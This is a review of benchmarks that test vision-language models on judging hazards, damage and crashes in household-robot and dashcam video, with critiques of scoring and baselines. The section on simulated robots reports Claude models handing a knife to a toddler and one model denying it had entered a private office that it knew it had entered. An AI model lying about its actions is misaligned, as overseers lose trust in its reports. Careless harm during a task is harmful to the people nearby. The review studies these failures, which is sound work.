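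Five people labelled each text scene and each video. For video, Jindal and colleagues required at least 60% agreement and kept only clips where the raters' times for the last possible intervention had a standard deviation below 1 second. This removes the most ambiguous cases, which a real monitor would still have to handle. The remaining labels are still somewhat uncertain. At that limit, the average of five raters' times is uncertain by about 0.45 seconds, nearly as much as the half-second tolerance used to score the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within that tolerance in 56% of videos, and some of its misses may be due to errors in the labels.

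A mean error of 0.75 seconds is still good for clips this short. If the correct moment were equally likely to fall anywhere in an eight-second clip, always answering "four seconds" would give a mean error of 2 seconds. A fixed answer would do better if the generated accidents tend to happen at a similar point in each clip, but Jindal and colleagues do not report a fixed-answer baseline.

In addition to 94 clips with a realistic injury, the video part has 193 without one, chosen because they might confuse a model. On the yes-or-no question about injury risk, a model that always answered "danger" would therefore score 33%, and one that always answered "no danger" would score 67%.

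### Later models

Later models have improved on the 2025 scores. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) tested Google's robotics models on text and video scenes from real injury reports. The models recognised injury risks more accurately than Gemini 3.0 Flash, by 6% in text and 10% in video. The paper gives no absolute scores, so readers can't tell how much of the gap between text and video remains.

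The robotics model is based on the baseline, Gemini 3.0 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (2026), the model's official description. This is close to the comparison missing from TouchSafeBench, between the same model with and without robotics training. The training seems to help, unless it only changed how readily the model warns.

Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report further gains on two safety benchmarks, one on following physical limits and one on noticing nearby people. The new model also identified when a critical event happened in a video with 91.3% accuracy and a mean error of 0.96 seconds. Those events were steps in a task, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, so the 0.96-second error can't be compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro's error of 0.75 seconds on injuries.

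Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to rely on the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage.

### How HomeSafe-Bench scores a warning

Pu and colleagues had two people annotate each video and mark the moments at which the danger develops. Four of these determine the score:

- intent onset, when the action first heads towards danger
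- intervention deadline, 0.2 seconds before the point of no return
- point of no return, after which harm is highly probable
- impact, when the harm happens

When a danger is latent, the clip's final frame counts as the moment of impact. For example, a clip might show a robot shutting a sealed container in a microwave and end before anything explodes.

In one video, a robot puts frozen nuggets into hot oil, which can make the oil splash. The onset is at 3.6 seconds and the point of no return is at 4.0 seconds. The table shows how many points a warning would earn at each stage, using the point values that reproduce the published overall scores.

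| Phase | When the warning comes | In this video | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature | Before intent onset | 0 to 3.6 s | 0 |
| Optimal | From onset to deadline | 3.6 to 3.8 s | 100 |
| Sub-optimal | From deadline to point of no return | 3.8 to 4.0 s | 50 |
| Irreversible | From point of no return to impact | From 4.0 s | 25 |
| Missed | After impact, or never | After impact | 0 |

InternVL3.5-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, received no credit for warning at 2.0 seconds that the robot might drop the food. Pu and colleagues call this a hallucinated risk because the arm's movement did not yet show where the food was going. Their two-model monitor, HD-Guard, stopped the robot at 4.12 seconds, just past the point of no return.

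The optimal phase in this video lasts 0.2 seconds, or two frames at the frame rate the models received. This is much shorter than the typical difference between two annotators' marks for the onset, so whether a model gets full points depends partly on which annotator's marks are used.

An early warning can also be sensible. Ice crystals fall from the nuggets earlier in the clip, and the hot oil is in view. A person who noticed both might object to putting icy food in hot oil well before 3.6 seconds, when the robot is easy to stop, and would also score zero. InternVL3.5-8B did not give that reason, so its zero seems fair. But the score depends only on timing, so if the model had warned at 3.7 seconds that the robot might drop the food, it would have scored 100 points despite giving the wrong reason.

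### Most warnings came too early

Pu and colleagues gave the models 10 frames per second, far more than the usual 1 or 2, so gaps between frames explain few of the errors. Each frame had the time printed in red in the corner. The models received the video in 2-second windows that started every 1.5 seconds. For each window, a model output either "Safe" or the time of the danger.

The table gives results for six of the sixteen models. All columns except the last are percentages of the 438 videos. The first row shows how a hypothetical alarm would score if it went off at the start of every video and no danger began in the first frame.

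| Judge | Flagged | Premature | Optimal | Sub-optimal | Irreversible | Missed | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant alarm | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97.0 | 53.9 | 22.2 | 9.8 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.0 | 47.0 | 18.0 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 17.4 | 24.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.1 | 37.9 | 13.9 | 9.8 | 9.1 | 29.2 | 21.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.6 | 66.9 | 14.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 18.4 |
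| Qwen3-VL-4B | 51.4 | 10.7 | 7.3 | 9.4 | 17.1 | 55.5 | 16.3 |
| VITA-1.5 | 88.8 | 76.7 | 7.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 13.9 | 8.3 |

InternVL3.5-8B flagged 97% of the hazards, but its warning was well timed in only 22% of videos and premature in 54%. GPT-5.1 flagged 75%, with 14% well timed and 38% premature. GPT-5.1 had fewer premature warnings partly because it gave fewer warnings overall. The two models differ more in how readily they warn than in how well they time their warnings. Of the warnings InternVL3.5-8B gave, 56% were premature and 23% were well timed, compared with 50% and 19% for GPT-5.1.

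The sliding windows probably contribute to the premature warnings, because a model gets several chances to raise a false alarm before the danger begins. If it wrongly warns in a share q of harmless windows, and n windows pass before the onset, the chance of at least one premature warning is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ,

assuming that the errors are independent. In the hot-oil video two windows end before the onset. A model that wrongly warned in 30% of harmless windows would be premature in about half of such videos. The same arithmetic applies to a real monitor, which would go through thousands of windows a day.

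The instructions also favoured early answers. They defined the model's mission as protecting the family, called for a timely warning and ended with a rule to focus on "the very beginning of the risky behavior". A model that reports a danger before the onset marked by the annotators may be over-applying that rule. Different instructions might move many warnings out of the premature phase, but would probably also cause more misses.

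Pu and colleagues also report effective warning precision, the share of a model's warnings that fall between onset and impact. Qwen3-VL-4B scored highest, at 66%. However, the measure includes warnings given after the point of no return, and half of Qwen3-VL-4B's counted warnings came that late. The model also missed more than half of the hazards. The overall score accounts for these problems better, and Qwen3-VL-4B ranks near the bottom on it.

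Pu and colleagues conclude that open-weight models have overtaken closed ones on this task. InternVL3.5-8B's lead over GPT-5.1 is too large to be due to the choice of 438 videos. But the only closed models in the comparison, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025 and have several successors, so the result is weak evidence about closed models in late 2026. Pu and colleagues also conclude that larger models are not always better. This is reasonable, although some of the smaller models' leads are slight. For example, InternVL3.5-2B scored 23.9 and InternVL3.5-4B scored 20.5, a difference that could easily be noise.

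### Recognising the objects but not the danger

In another video, a robot puts a sealed plastic container into a microwave. GPT-5.1 correctly identified both objects, described the movement as gentle and free of collisions, and answered "Safe". When the robot closed the door, the model noted that it had not hit anything or anyone. The model considered only the danger of contact and never mentioned that a sealed container can burst when heated.

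This failure differs from overlooking the pill. The model perceived everything it needed, and it would probably have answered a text question about heating sealed containers correctly. Something in the video task, perhaps the instruction's examples of robots hitting people and dropping things, kept it from applying that knowledge.

Pu and colleagues tried to count both kinds of failure. When a model wrongly answered "Safe", they checked whether its explanation mentioned the relevant objects. For latent dangers like the microwave, Qwen3-VL-30B mentioned the objects but failed to anticipate the hazard in 45.6% of its answers. The counts do not show which failure is more common overall, because they counted overlooked objects only in videos of direct danger, such as collisions and hot surfaces, and failures of reasoning only in videos of latent danger.

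### A test without harmless videos

All 438 videos in HomeSafe-Bench contain a hazard, so the constant alarm in the table gets a perfect detection rate and can be distinguished from real detection only by its timing. VITA-1.5 comes close to this behavior, since it flagged 89% of hazards but warned too early in 77% of videos.

Timing measures identify a model that always warns immediately, but they are a poor substitute for testing it on harmless videos. Premature warnings occur in clips that are about to become dangerous, often with the hot oil or knife already in view. The results therefore don't show how often the same model would stop a robot that is frying thawed food or folding laundry. Pu and colleagues use the term "false-alarm rate" for premature warnings, but HomeSafe-Bench doesn't measure false alarms in harmless videos.

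An alarm that always goes off at a fixed time, say three seconds, might also score well on the timing measures without using the video, because it would fall in the optimal phase of some videos by luck. Pu and colleagues do not report what the best fixed time would score, so it is hard to tell how much of InternVL3.5-8B's 22% reflects an understanding of the scene.

### What generated footage can get wrong

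A video generator produces frames that look plausible but, unlike a simulator, does not calculate mass, force or friction. A cup can slide without a push, a hand can merge with the handle it is holding, and liquid can pour out of a container without lowering the level inside. In both studies, human reviewers removed clips that broke the laws of physics, which should eliminate the obvious cases.

Small timing errors are harder to notice and matter more for this kind of test. A cup takes about 0.43 seconds to fall from a worktop 90 centimetres high. If a cup in a generated video took 0.6 seconds, few reviewers would object, but the extra 0.17 seconds is almost as long as the 0.2 seconds between Pu and colleagues' deadline and their point of no return. A model that accurately judges how fast things fall could lose points because the video's timing is wrong.

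Generated video also comes without measurements, such as the temperature of the oil or the force of an impact, so people have to supply every label by watching. A simulator computed the motion in the BEHAVIOR clips, so comparing results on the two kinds of footage would show whether the generated clips distort the scores. Pu and colleagues break down their results by type of danger, severity and difficulty, but not by source.

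The clips are also unusually clear. The template for the Veo prompts sets out a starting situation, a trigger, a climax and a consequence, and its example camera style is a stable view from outside with the focus following the subject. A robot's own cameras are lower, shakier and often blocked by its arm. Models may do worse on that footage than on clips that centre on the accident.

Models have trouble with early warning in real recordings too. *RiskCueBench* (2026) tests whether VLMs can predict real-life incidents from early signs, and finds that they do much worse than people. In its protest footage, F1 fell as the time between the first sign and the incident grew from 1 to 20 seconds. Protests are very different from household accidents, but the result makes it less likely that the poor timing in HomeSafe-Bench is due only to generated video.

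### From written scenes to a simulated robot

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026), a newer study from Anthropic's fellows programme, compares text with a simulated world in the same situations, which ASIMOV-2.0 does not do. It tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when they read about a scenario and said what they would do, but they did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same scenario. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had.

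Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings. This fits the gap between text and video in ASIMOV-2.0 and suggests that the gap persists in much newer models. But the study tests how well models act, not how well they judge video. A model controlling a robot has to perceive the scene, choose an action and keep track of what it has already done, and a mistake at any of these steps could put the knife in front of the toddler. The same model might recognise the danger immediately in a recording of another robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so 30 in 100 is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home.

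## Ratings of likely damage to objects and people

A robot that bumps a sofa cushion and a robot that knocks over a wine glass have both collided with something, but probably only the second has done any damage. A judge that could rate the damage would let a developer keep the first recording and discard the second. To rate the likely damage to a fragile object, the model has to recognise the material, estimate the speed and force of the contact, and predict its effect.

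### What a camera can show

Material is usually the easiest factor to judge, because an egg or a paper cup is recognisable in a single frame. Some relevant differences are not visible, such as whether a carton is full or empty. Estimating speed takes at least two frames with known times and some idea of distance. A model has to infer force from motion or a visible effect, because an image does not show it directly.

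How well that can work depends on the kind of contact. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, built a damage model for household simulators that treats impacts and squeezing separately. For each part of an object, their program adds up the components of contact force that lie along the part's acceleration (F∥) and those at right angles to it (F⊥). It then computes

load = α F∥ + β F⊥

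damage = Λ × max(load − threshold, 0)

and subtracts the damage from a health value that starts at 100. F∥ mostly captures impacts, which change an object's motion, while F⊥ captures squeezing and pressing, which may move nothing. The constants depend on the object. A paper cup, for example, deforms more easily when squeezed than when dropped. Below the threshold, a contact does no damage.

A model could estimate a falling object's impact speed from the height of the fall. A 300-gram mug that falls 90 centimetres, for example, lands at about 4.2 metres per second. The force of the impact also depends on how quickly the mug stops. It averages about 250 newtons if tile stops the mug in 5 milliseconds, and about 25 newtons if thick carpet stops it in 50. The tile impact is far too short to follow even at 30 frames per second, so the model has to infer the stopping time from the floor's appearance.

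Squeezing is harder to judge because light and hard grips on a stiff object look almost identical. In the *ManiPhysicsBench* simulations (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), the controller drives the gripper's jaws towards a target opening, and force builds up when the object resists. A stiff object stops the jaws in nearly the same place whether they press lightly or hard. The difference becomes visible when the object gives way, but an egg is already damaged by then.

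Park and colleagues calculated how often robot policies would squeeze objects hard enough to damage them. They used published measurements of materials to work out the force at which each grasp would crack or crush the object, then compared it with the contact force in the simulator. Ten policies on one simulated robot completed 48.3% of attempts with six of the more fragile objects, but only 13.5% without exceeding the damage threshold. For eggs, the figures were 45.0% and 0.8%.

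The simulator treats every object as rigid, so its video would show an intact egg even after a grip that should have crushed it, leaving a VLM no visible damage to detect. The damage figures are predictions that Park and colleagues have not yet checked on a physical robot. The figures also depend on the gripper's settings and leave out drops and impacts.

### Damage ratings from still images

In *Damage Risk Quantification for Robot Collisions Using Vision-Language Models*, Kiemel, Öztop and Asfour tested whether VLMs can rate damage before it happens. They generated 100 photorealistic images, each showing an object or substance about to hit a robot. They prompted GPT-5.2, GLM-4.6V, Qwen3-VL-235B and Llama 4 Maverick to assume a collision and rate the risk of damage to the robot, or to the object, from 0 to 10.

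| Category | Rated damage to the robot | Rated damage to the object |
|---|---|---|
| Soft objects | Lowest | Lowest, with a wide spread |
| Mushrooms, plants | Lowest | High |
| Animals | Medium | High |
| Water, dust | Medium, with large differences between models | Left out |
| Bulky objects, sharp objects | Highest | Different from model to model |

The paper plots only the average rating for each category, not scores for single objects, but its examples explain some of the spread. Soft objects include plush toys, which would survive almost any collision, and balloons, which may burst. Bulky objects include wrenches and stones. GLM-4.6V gave bulky objects a low risk of damage, unlike the other three models. For water and dust, Kiemel and colleagues point out that the images do not show whether the robot is waterproof or dustproof.

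They conclude that VLMs can produce plausible ratings, which is fair for the broad ordering of categories, but they had no measured damage to compare the ratings with. They call GLM-4.6V's low rating for bulky objects reasonable because wrenches and stones are sturdy. If so, the other models rated the same objects too high, and finding out by how much would require crash tests or repair records.

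It is also hard to tell from the ratings what the models got from the image. A model given only the words "a wrench is flying towards a robot" might produce the same number, and Kiemel and colleagues report no text-only comparison. A still image also contains no direct information about speed. They suggest using the relative speed, where known, as a scaling factor. Simply multiplying the rating by speed would be crude, though, because impact energy grows with the square of the speed and a slow enough contact does no damage.

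### Danger levels from a robot's own camera

For danger to people, Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, used 1,243 real images from a mobile robot's camera. They sorted the images by hand into four levels:

- high (222 images): a person is so close that collision or discomfort is unavoidable unless the robot acts at once
- moderate (407): a person is close enough that the robot should change its path
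- low (299): a person is present at a safe distance
- minimum (315): there is no risk from closeness

These levels describe how near a person is, which is only one factor in how badly the robot could hurt them. Rudas and Kuzmenko tested three small open-weight models, then fine-tuned them on 200 other images, 50 per level. The results in the table are averages over three prompts. Weighted F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for the four levels, weighted by the number of images in each level.

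| Model | Fine-tuning | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Recall on high danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | None | 0.304 | 0.228 | 0.026 |
| | One round | 0.300 | 0.230 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 0.280 | 0.219 | 0.395 |
| | One round | 0.254 | 0.211 | 0.432 |
| | Two rounds | 0.276 | 0.234 | 0.440 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | None | 0.288 | 0.212 | 0.016 |
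| | One round | 0.289 | 0.238 | 0.069 |
| | Two rounds | 0.274 | 0.227 | 0.055 |

Every model's average weighted F1 was slightly below that of random guessing, with or without fine-tuning. The largest gain from fine-tuning was 0.026. Answering "moderate" for every image would give an accuracy of about 0.33, higher than that of any model in the table.

Qwen2.5-VL recognised far more of the high-danger images than the other two. With the longest prompt and one round of fine-tuning, its recall on them reached 0.79. But its precision was very low, and a model that answered "high" every time would have a recall of 1. Rudas and Kuzmenko say that they have not shown this version to be usable as a safety system. (They also report that the shortest prompt gave the best weighted F1, with an average of 0.303. That is higher than the 0.290 they give for the best single configuration, which used the same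 prompt, so the comparison of prompts is hard to interpret.)

The models also had to draw a box around the person. Rudas and Kuzmenko scored each box by its overlap with the correct one, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The average score was 0.204 when the danger level was right and 0.215 when it was wrong. A correct rating of "high" is therefore poor evidence that the model located the person in danger.

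None of the three models has more than 4 billion parameters, so the results don't show what the largest models can do. The labels are also uncertain because Rudas and Kuzmenko judged closeness by eye, without fixed distances.

### How severe the models think an accident is

HomeSafe-Bench, the set of simulated and AI-generated household accidents, includes a test of how well models rate an accident's severity from video. Annotators graded each accident from L1 to L4 by the likely injury or cost. Pu and colleagues found that models, especially the smallest, tended to rate accidents as more severe than the annotators did. Some mid-sized models often rated them too low, which is the more dangerous error if a robot uses the rating to decide whether to stop. InternVL3.5-8B came closest to the annotators, though it still made noticeable errors. Pu and colleagues call this 8-billion-parameter model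 large, but it is large only compared with the others tested.

Overrating severity did not make a model more likely to flag hazardous videos. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, the paper's example of a small model that overrates hazards, flagged only 13% of the hazardous videos in the main test, the lowest share of any model. A developer who wanted a cautious monitor could easily choose the wrong model based on severity ratings alone.

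Pu and colleagues suggest that judging severity depends on understanding timing, because the models that were better at finding when a danger starts also graded severity better. The same pattern could equally arise because some models are better in general.

### Crushed, spilled and dropped objects on video

Ratings of still images can test whether a model knows, for example, that eggs are fragile, but a model judging video must also notice when a robot crushes one. *VLM-DEWM* (2026), a study of robot planning in manufacturing, reports that models given only the current image consistently mistook an object slipping from the gripper in transit for a successful placement and moved on to the next step. The image after a slip shows an empty gripper, which could mean that the robot placed the object, dropped it or never picked it up.

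Models can still miss faults when given the whole video. In an example from *O-VAD* (2026), a study of industrial video, a machine repeatedly crushes the cardboard core of a paper roll. GPT-5 described the rotation and the stop but missed the crushing. In another example, Qwen3-VL-32B reported no spills although a pipette was dripping. The paper's own system, which tracked each object and noted its condition over time, caught both faults. The paper presents these examples as successes of that system, so they don't show how common such errors are.

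*RoboGrade* measures how often judges rate harm correctly in real robot recordings. It defines minor harm as harm with no lasting effect, such as a bump, a few spilled drops, or a dropped object that stays intact and within reach. Severe harm has a lasting effect that the robot can't undo, such as breakage, a large spill, an object lost over the edge of the table, or hitting a person. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of eleven judges overall, was right on more than 93% of the clips without harm but only 34.1% of the 132 clips with severe harm. The five best judges were all wrong on the same 63 of those 132 clips.

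A judge also had to place each harmful event within about three seconds of the reference time, so in some of these errors the judge may have noticed the harm but got its time wrong. The reference labels also come from video. Another VLM, GPT-6.1 Sol, drafted them, and people reviewed about half of the episodes. Neither the VLM nor the reviewers had force measurements, so a hard squeeze that left no mark would count as harmless.

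Damaged packages were particularly difficult. Of the 48 severe-harm clips from *ARMBench* (2023), a collection of Amazon warehouse recordings, Claude correctly labelled 9 and Qwen3.8-27B correctly labelled 1. Without these clips, Claude's share of correct labels would still be about 43%, so they explain only part of its low score.

The ARMBench labels depend less on video than most labels do. A technician operating the robot recorded whether each package had opened or come apart, and annotators then checked the recording. A video network trained on this data in 2023 detected 73% of the damaged packages, with a false-alarm rate of 13%. The network had a different test set and didn't have to give a time or a severity, so its result is not directly comparable with Claude's 9 out of 48. But it suggests that the evidence is visible in most of the recordings and that general-purpose models often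 fail to use it.

*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that training helps. On ARMBench videos, three open-weight models scored between 0.48 and 0.50 at separating failures from successes, about the same as guessing. Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, scored 0.59, or 0.65 with three worked examples. A 7-billion-parameter model that Qi and colleagues trained on warehouse failures scored 0.725.

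ARMBench puts the requirement for warehouse use at more than 95% recall with a false-alarm rate below 1%, and even the trained models fall well short of it. The 2023 network has a false-alarm rate of 13%, so it would wrongly flag 130 of every 1,000 undamaged packages.

### Video with force measurements

The best ground truth for rough handling would be force or touch readings recorded alongside the video. Such recordings exist, but researchers have mainly used them to train robots. *OmniVTLA* (2025) describes 252 videos of people or devices touching 56 objects, with 270,000 synchronised force readings. *TaF-VLA* (2026) describes more than 10,000 real episodes, some with fragile objects, and adds written descriptions of the forces. *Tabero* (2026) uses simulated touch to score robot policies on gentleness as well as success. None of these papers tests a VLM as a judge, and studies that compare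 a VLM's judgement of a video with measured force seem to be very rare.

One result suggests that vision may be more useful here than the physics implies. *Learning Gentle Grasping Using Vision, Sound, and Touch* (2025) trained a network on a robot hand's grasps, using the sound of each grasp to judge how gentle it was. Over 1,500 trials, adding touch to vision improved the network's predictions by only 3.27%. However, the network was also given the grasp the robot was about to make and had been trained on that particular hand, advantages that a VLM watching an unfamiliar robot lacks.

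A direct test would use videos of the same robot gripping the same kind of object, sometimes with enough force to damage it and sometimes with less. Clips that end before any damage is visible would test whether a model can detect excessive force, and clips that continue until the damage is visible would test whether it notices the damage.

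## Dashcam and roadside footage of crashes and near misses

Road footage includes many real crashes with known times of impact, and robot laboratories mostly lack such video. Moura, Zhu and Zvitia (2025), in *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge*, released 1,500 clips of about 40 seconds each from the dashcam company Nexar. Half show normal driving, and the other half contain 400 collisions and 350 near-collisions, according to *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026). Each collision or near-collision is labeled with the time it happened and the time it first became predictable. Near-collisions count as dangerous because the driver only just escaped, for example by braking hard, whereas TouchSafeBench counts near misses between robots and people as harmless.

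### Time to collision

Time to collision is the time left before two road users touch if neither changes speed or direction. For a gap d that closes at speed v,

time to collision = d / v.

A 12-metre gap that closes at 8 metres per second leaves 12 / 8 = 1.5 seconds before impact. If the driver takes one second to react, only 4 metres remain. Braking in time then requires a deceleration of v² / 2d = 64 / 8 = 8 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit for an ordinary car on a dry road. If the driver had reacted instantly, 2.7 metres per second squared would have been enough.

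A camera can estimate this time without knowing the distance, because an object's apparent width grows as the gap shrinks. In the example, the gap is 8 metres after half a second, so the car ahead looks about one and a half times as wide as it did at the start.

In *BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025), ten annotators with defensive-driving certificates marked when they would start to react. The median consensus time over 726 events was 1.70 seconds before impact, and 90% of the times fell between 0.70 and 3.47 seconds.

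Time to collision works best when one car follows another. *Observe Before You Alert* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) points out that warning systems based on such measures need hand-set thresholds, which may not suit other road layouts, weather or lighting. This is one reason to try models that learn from video instead.

### Describing the scene and explaining the crash

Gan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CrashSight*, tested how well VLMs understand crashes filmed by roadside cameras. They produced 13,016 four-option multiple-choice questions from 250 clips of 5 to 70 seconds. They tested six models as released and two more that they had trained on part of the data. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the best model of each kind.

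| Subject of the question | InternVL3-8B, as released | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, weather and light | 72.4 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Who was involved | 58.1 | 63.2 | 94.7 |
| How the vehicles collided | 61.1 | 68.7 | 93.8 |
| Cause and fault | 71.3 | 83.9 | 94.5 |
| State of things after the crash | 80.3 | 84.3 | 95.1 |
| Order of events | 85.7 | 76.2 | 94.8 |
| Misleading or unanswerable questions | 82.2 | 97.8 | 99.2 |
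| All questions | 68.7 | 76.4 | 94.7 |

The scores that Gan and colleagues report fit a difficulty with small visual details better than they fit the paper's conclusion that the models describe scenes well but struggle with time and cause. The models did worst at recognising who was involved and how the vehicles collided, both of which depend on small details in a wide view. InternVL3-8B did best on the order of events, although the published error counts suggest that the test had only a few dozen such questions. Those questions also don't show whether a model can give the time of a crash in seconds.

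Training helped the models most with learning when to answer "cannot be determined", and much less with identifying the vehicles and people. Gan and colleagues trained only the language part of the model and left the vision encoder unchanged, which may explain the difference. The models also received very few frames (the paper gives both four and eight per clip). With eight frames spread over 70 seconds, the whole crash can easily fall between two of them.

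None of the models has more than 8 billion parameters. A larger InternVL3 model wrote the questions, which may have favoured the smaller InternVL3 models in the test.

In *AUTOPILOT VQA*, Damodharan, Alshami and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition on more than 600 dashcam clips. About 27% of the clips show collisions and 11% show near misses. Each clip has 28 questions, on topics ranging from the weather to who was at fault and what could have prevented the incident. The best of 59 teams averaged 0.658 accuracy over all questions, and many entries scored around 0.39 to 0.40.

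Damodharan and colleagues suggest that the errors are concentrated in questions about cause, but they publish no scores by category. Some descriptive questions are easy to answer without watching the video. About 70% of incidents happen in daylight and 83% of clips show a dry road, so "day" and "dry" would usually be correct. An average over all questions is therefore a poor measure of how well a system understands the incident itself.

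*Understanding Real-World Traffic Safety through RoadSafe365 Benchmark* (Liu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognize the setting separately from whether they recognize the accident or violation. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified the time of day in 83% of the test clips, the weather in 75% and the type of area in 79%. It identified the type of accident or violation in only 51%, compared with 25% for guessing, and that was the highest score of twelve models. Another Gemini model drafted the labels before people checked them, so the comparison between Gemini and its competitors may be slightly unfair, but this can't explain why every model scored lower on the accident than on the time of day.

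Fault is harder to test because the video may not contain the answer. In *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tamura and Shin (2026) asked GPT-5 to divide responsibility for dashcam crashes between the driver and the other party. GPT-5 matched the reference answers on the main responsible party in 89% of cases and on the exact percentage in 38.5%, but another language model had produced those answers. GPT-5 also received written notes on the accident's causes and how to prevent it, along with the frames. Without the frames, its score on the main party fell to 62.6%, but Tamura and Shin also removed most of the notes in that condition, so the drop doesn't show how much the frames helped.

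### Finding the moment of impact

A road collision happens at a definite time. *Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Detection via a Coarse-to-Fine VLM-Tracking Pipeline* (Saha, Mannan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a competition that uses 2,027 real clips from roadside cameras. A system has to give the time of the accident, its location in the image and one of five collision types. Competitors had no labelled real footage to train on.

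The accident takes up about 0.1 to 0.5 seconds of a 30-second clip. Saha and colleagues found that sampling 4 frames per second often misses the contact, and that an uncertain model tends to place the crash at the middle of the clip. In a 30-second clip, that guess would be off by 7.5 seconds on average if crashes were spread evenly, yet it looks as precise as a real observation. Cutting six seconds from the start of the clip could expose the guess, because the correct time would move by six seconds but the midpoint by only three. Saha and colleagues noticed the bias while inspecting suspicious outputs and don't report how common it is.

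Their system looks at each clip twice:

1. Qwen3-VL-32B receives up to 60 frames, sampled at 2 per second and marked with their times, and gives a rough time for the crash.
2. The software selects the four seconds around that time. A detector finds the vehicles and a tracker follows them at the video's full frame rate, so that each keeps the same label.
3. The VLM receives 24 frames from this window, with a labelled box around each vehicle and the coordinates of the boxes written out as text. It then gives a final time, place and collision type.

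The second look has a frame every sixth of a second instead of every half second, so a short impact is three times as likely to appear in a frame. The competition scores time, place and type from 0 to 1 and takes the harmonic mean of the three scores, which falls sharply if any one of them is low.

| System | Time | Place | Type | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the organisers' systems, combined | 0.343 | 0.488 | 0.433 | 0.412 |
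| Two-pass system | 0.549 | 0.468 | 0.503 | 0.504 |

Timing improved a lot, but the second pass probably accounts for little of the gain. When Saha and colleagues gave a VLM the whole clip just once, the combined score was already 0.479, and all the later steps together raised it by about 0.025. Most of the lead over the organisers' systems therefore seems to come from the VLM. Saha and colleagues don't report separate time scores for each step, so the second pass may have improved timing more than it improved the combined score.

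Several errors remain. In a sideswipe, the first contact is slight, so the model may choose a moment when the vehicles only pass close to each other. The detector often misses vehicles at night. The tracker can also drop a car that enters the frame late, and at junctions that car often causes the crash. Each clip takes 40 to 90 seconds to process on a high-end graphics processor, so the method suits reviewing recordings but not live alarms.

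*SynCrash* (2026) uses a trained video network instead of a language model to estimate when a crash happens. The network scores short, overlapping pieces of the clip, and the middle of the highest-scoring piece is the estimate. The network has no built-in bias toward the middle of the whole clip, but it needs labelled crashes to learn from.

### Contact or near miss

In *VLM-AutoDrive*, Bhat, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs to sort Nexar clips of 4 to 6 seconds into collisions, near-collisions and normal driving, with 66 test clips of each. As released, Cosmos-Reason1, an NVIDIA model for physical reasoning, recognised none of the collisions and labelled nearly every clip normal driving. Training on Nexar footage raised its accuracy from 35% to 77%, and that of NVILA-8B, a general video model, from 39% to 86%.

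Even after training, Cosmos-Reason1 missed 30 of the 66 collisions. The published precision and recall imply that it labelled at least 20 of those 30 as near-collisions. NVILA-8B missed 20 and labelled at least 15 of them as near-collisions. So the trained models usually detected that something dangerous had happened, but were much less reliable at detecting whether the vehicles had touched. This confusion is harmless in a driver alert, since both events deserve a warning, but it is a serious error for a judge that has to decide whether there was any damage.

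Some of these clips may not show whether a collision happened. *iFinder* (2025) describes two Nexar clips, one in which a car cuts in front of the camera and one in which the camera car brakes just behind a vehicle. Neither shows any damage or jolt, and even people can't tell whether there was contact.

Bhat and colleagues got much higher accuracy when they trained and tested a model at higher frame rates: 41% at 1 frame per second, 66% at 15 and 76% at 30. But when Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, doubled the rate from 1 to 2 frames per second for models without such training, the models' scores on accident warnings fell, with Qwen3-VL-4B dropping from 41.8 to 30.0. A model apparently has to learn to use closely spaced frames before they improve its answers.

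### When to warn a driver

*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can warn of an accident before it happens. It used 481 dangerous videos and, unlike HomeSafe-Bench, 259 harmless ones. To count as fully correct, a model's first warning had to come after the danger became visible and at least one second before the accident, and it had to name the right source of danger. None of the 13 models managed this in more than 20% of the dangerous videos.

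Models that detected more dangers also raised more false alarms (correlation 0.64). The problem was worst in driving, where the models warned about ordinary traffic almost as readily as about traffic that led to a crash. In homes, they detected a moderate share of dangers with few false alarms. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models respond to how busy a scene looks. Cars routinely come close to each other, while an infant climbing over the side of a crib is unusual.

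As in HomeSafe-Bench, overlapping windows may inflate the number of false alarms. A new window starts every 0.3 seconds, so a model has about 124 chances to raise a false alarm in a 40-second Nexar clip.

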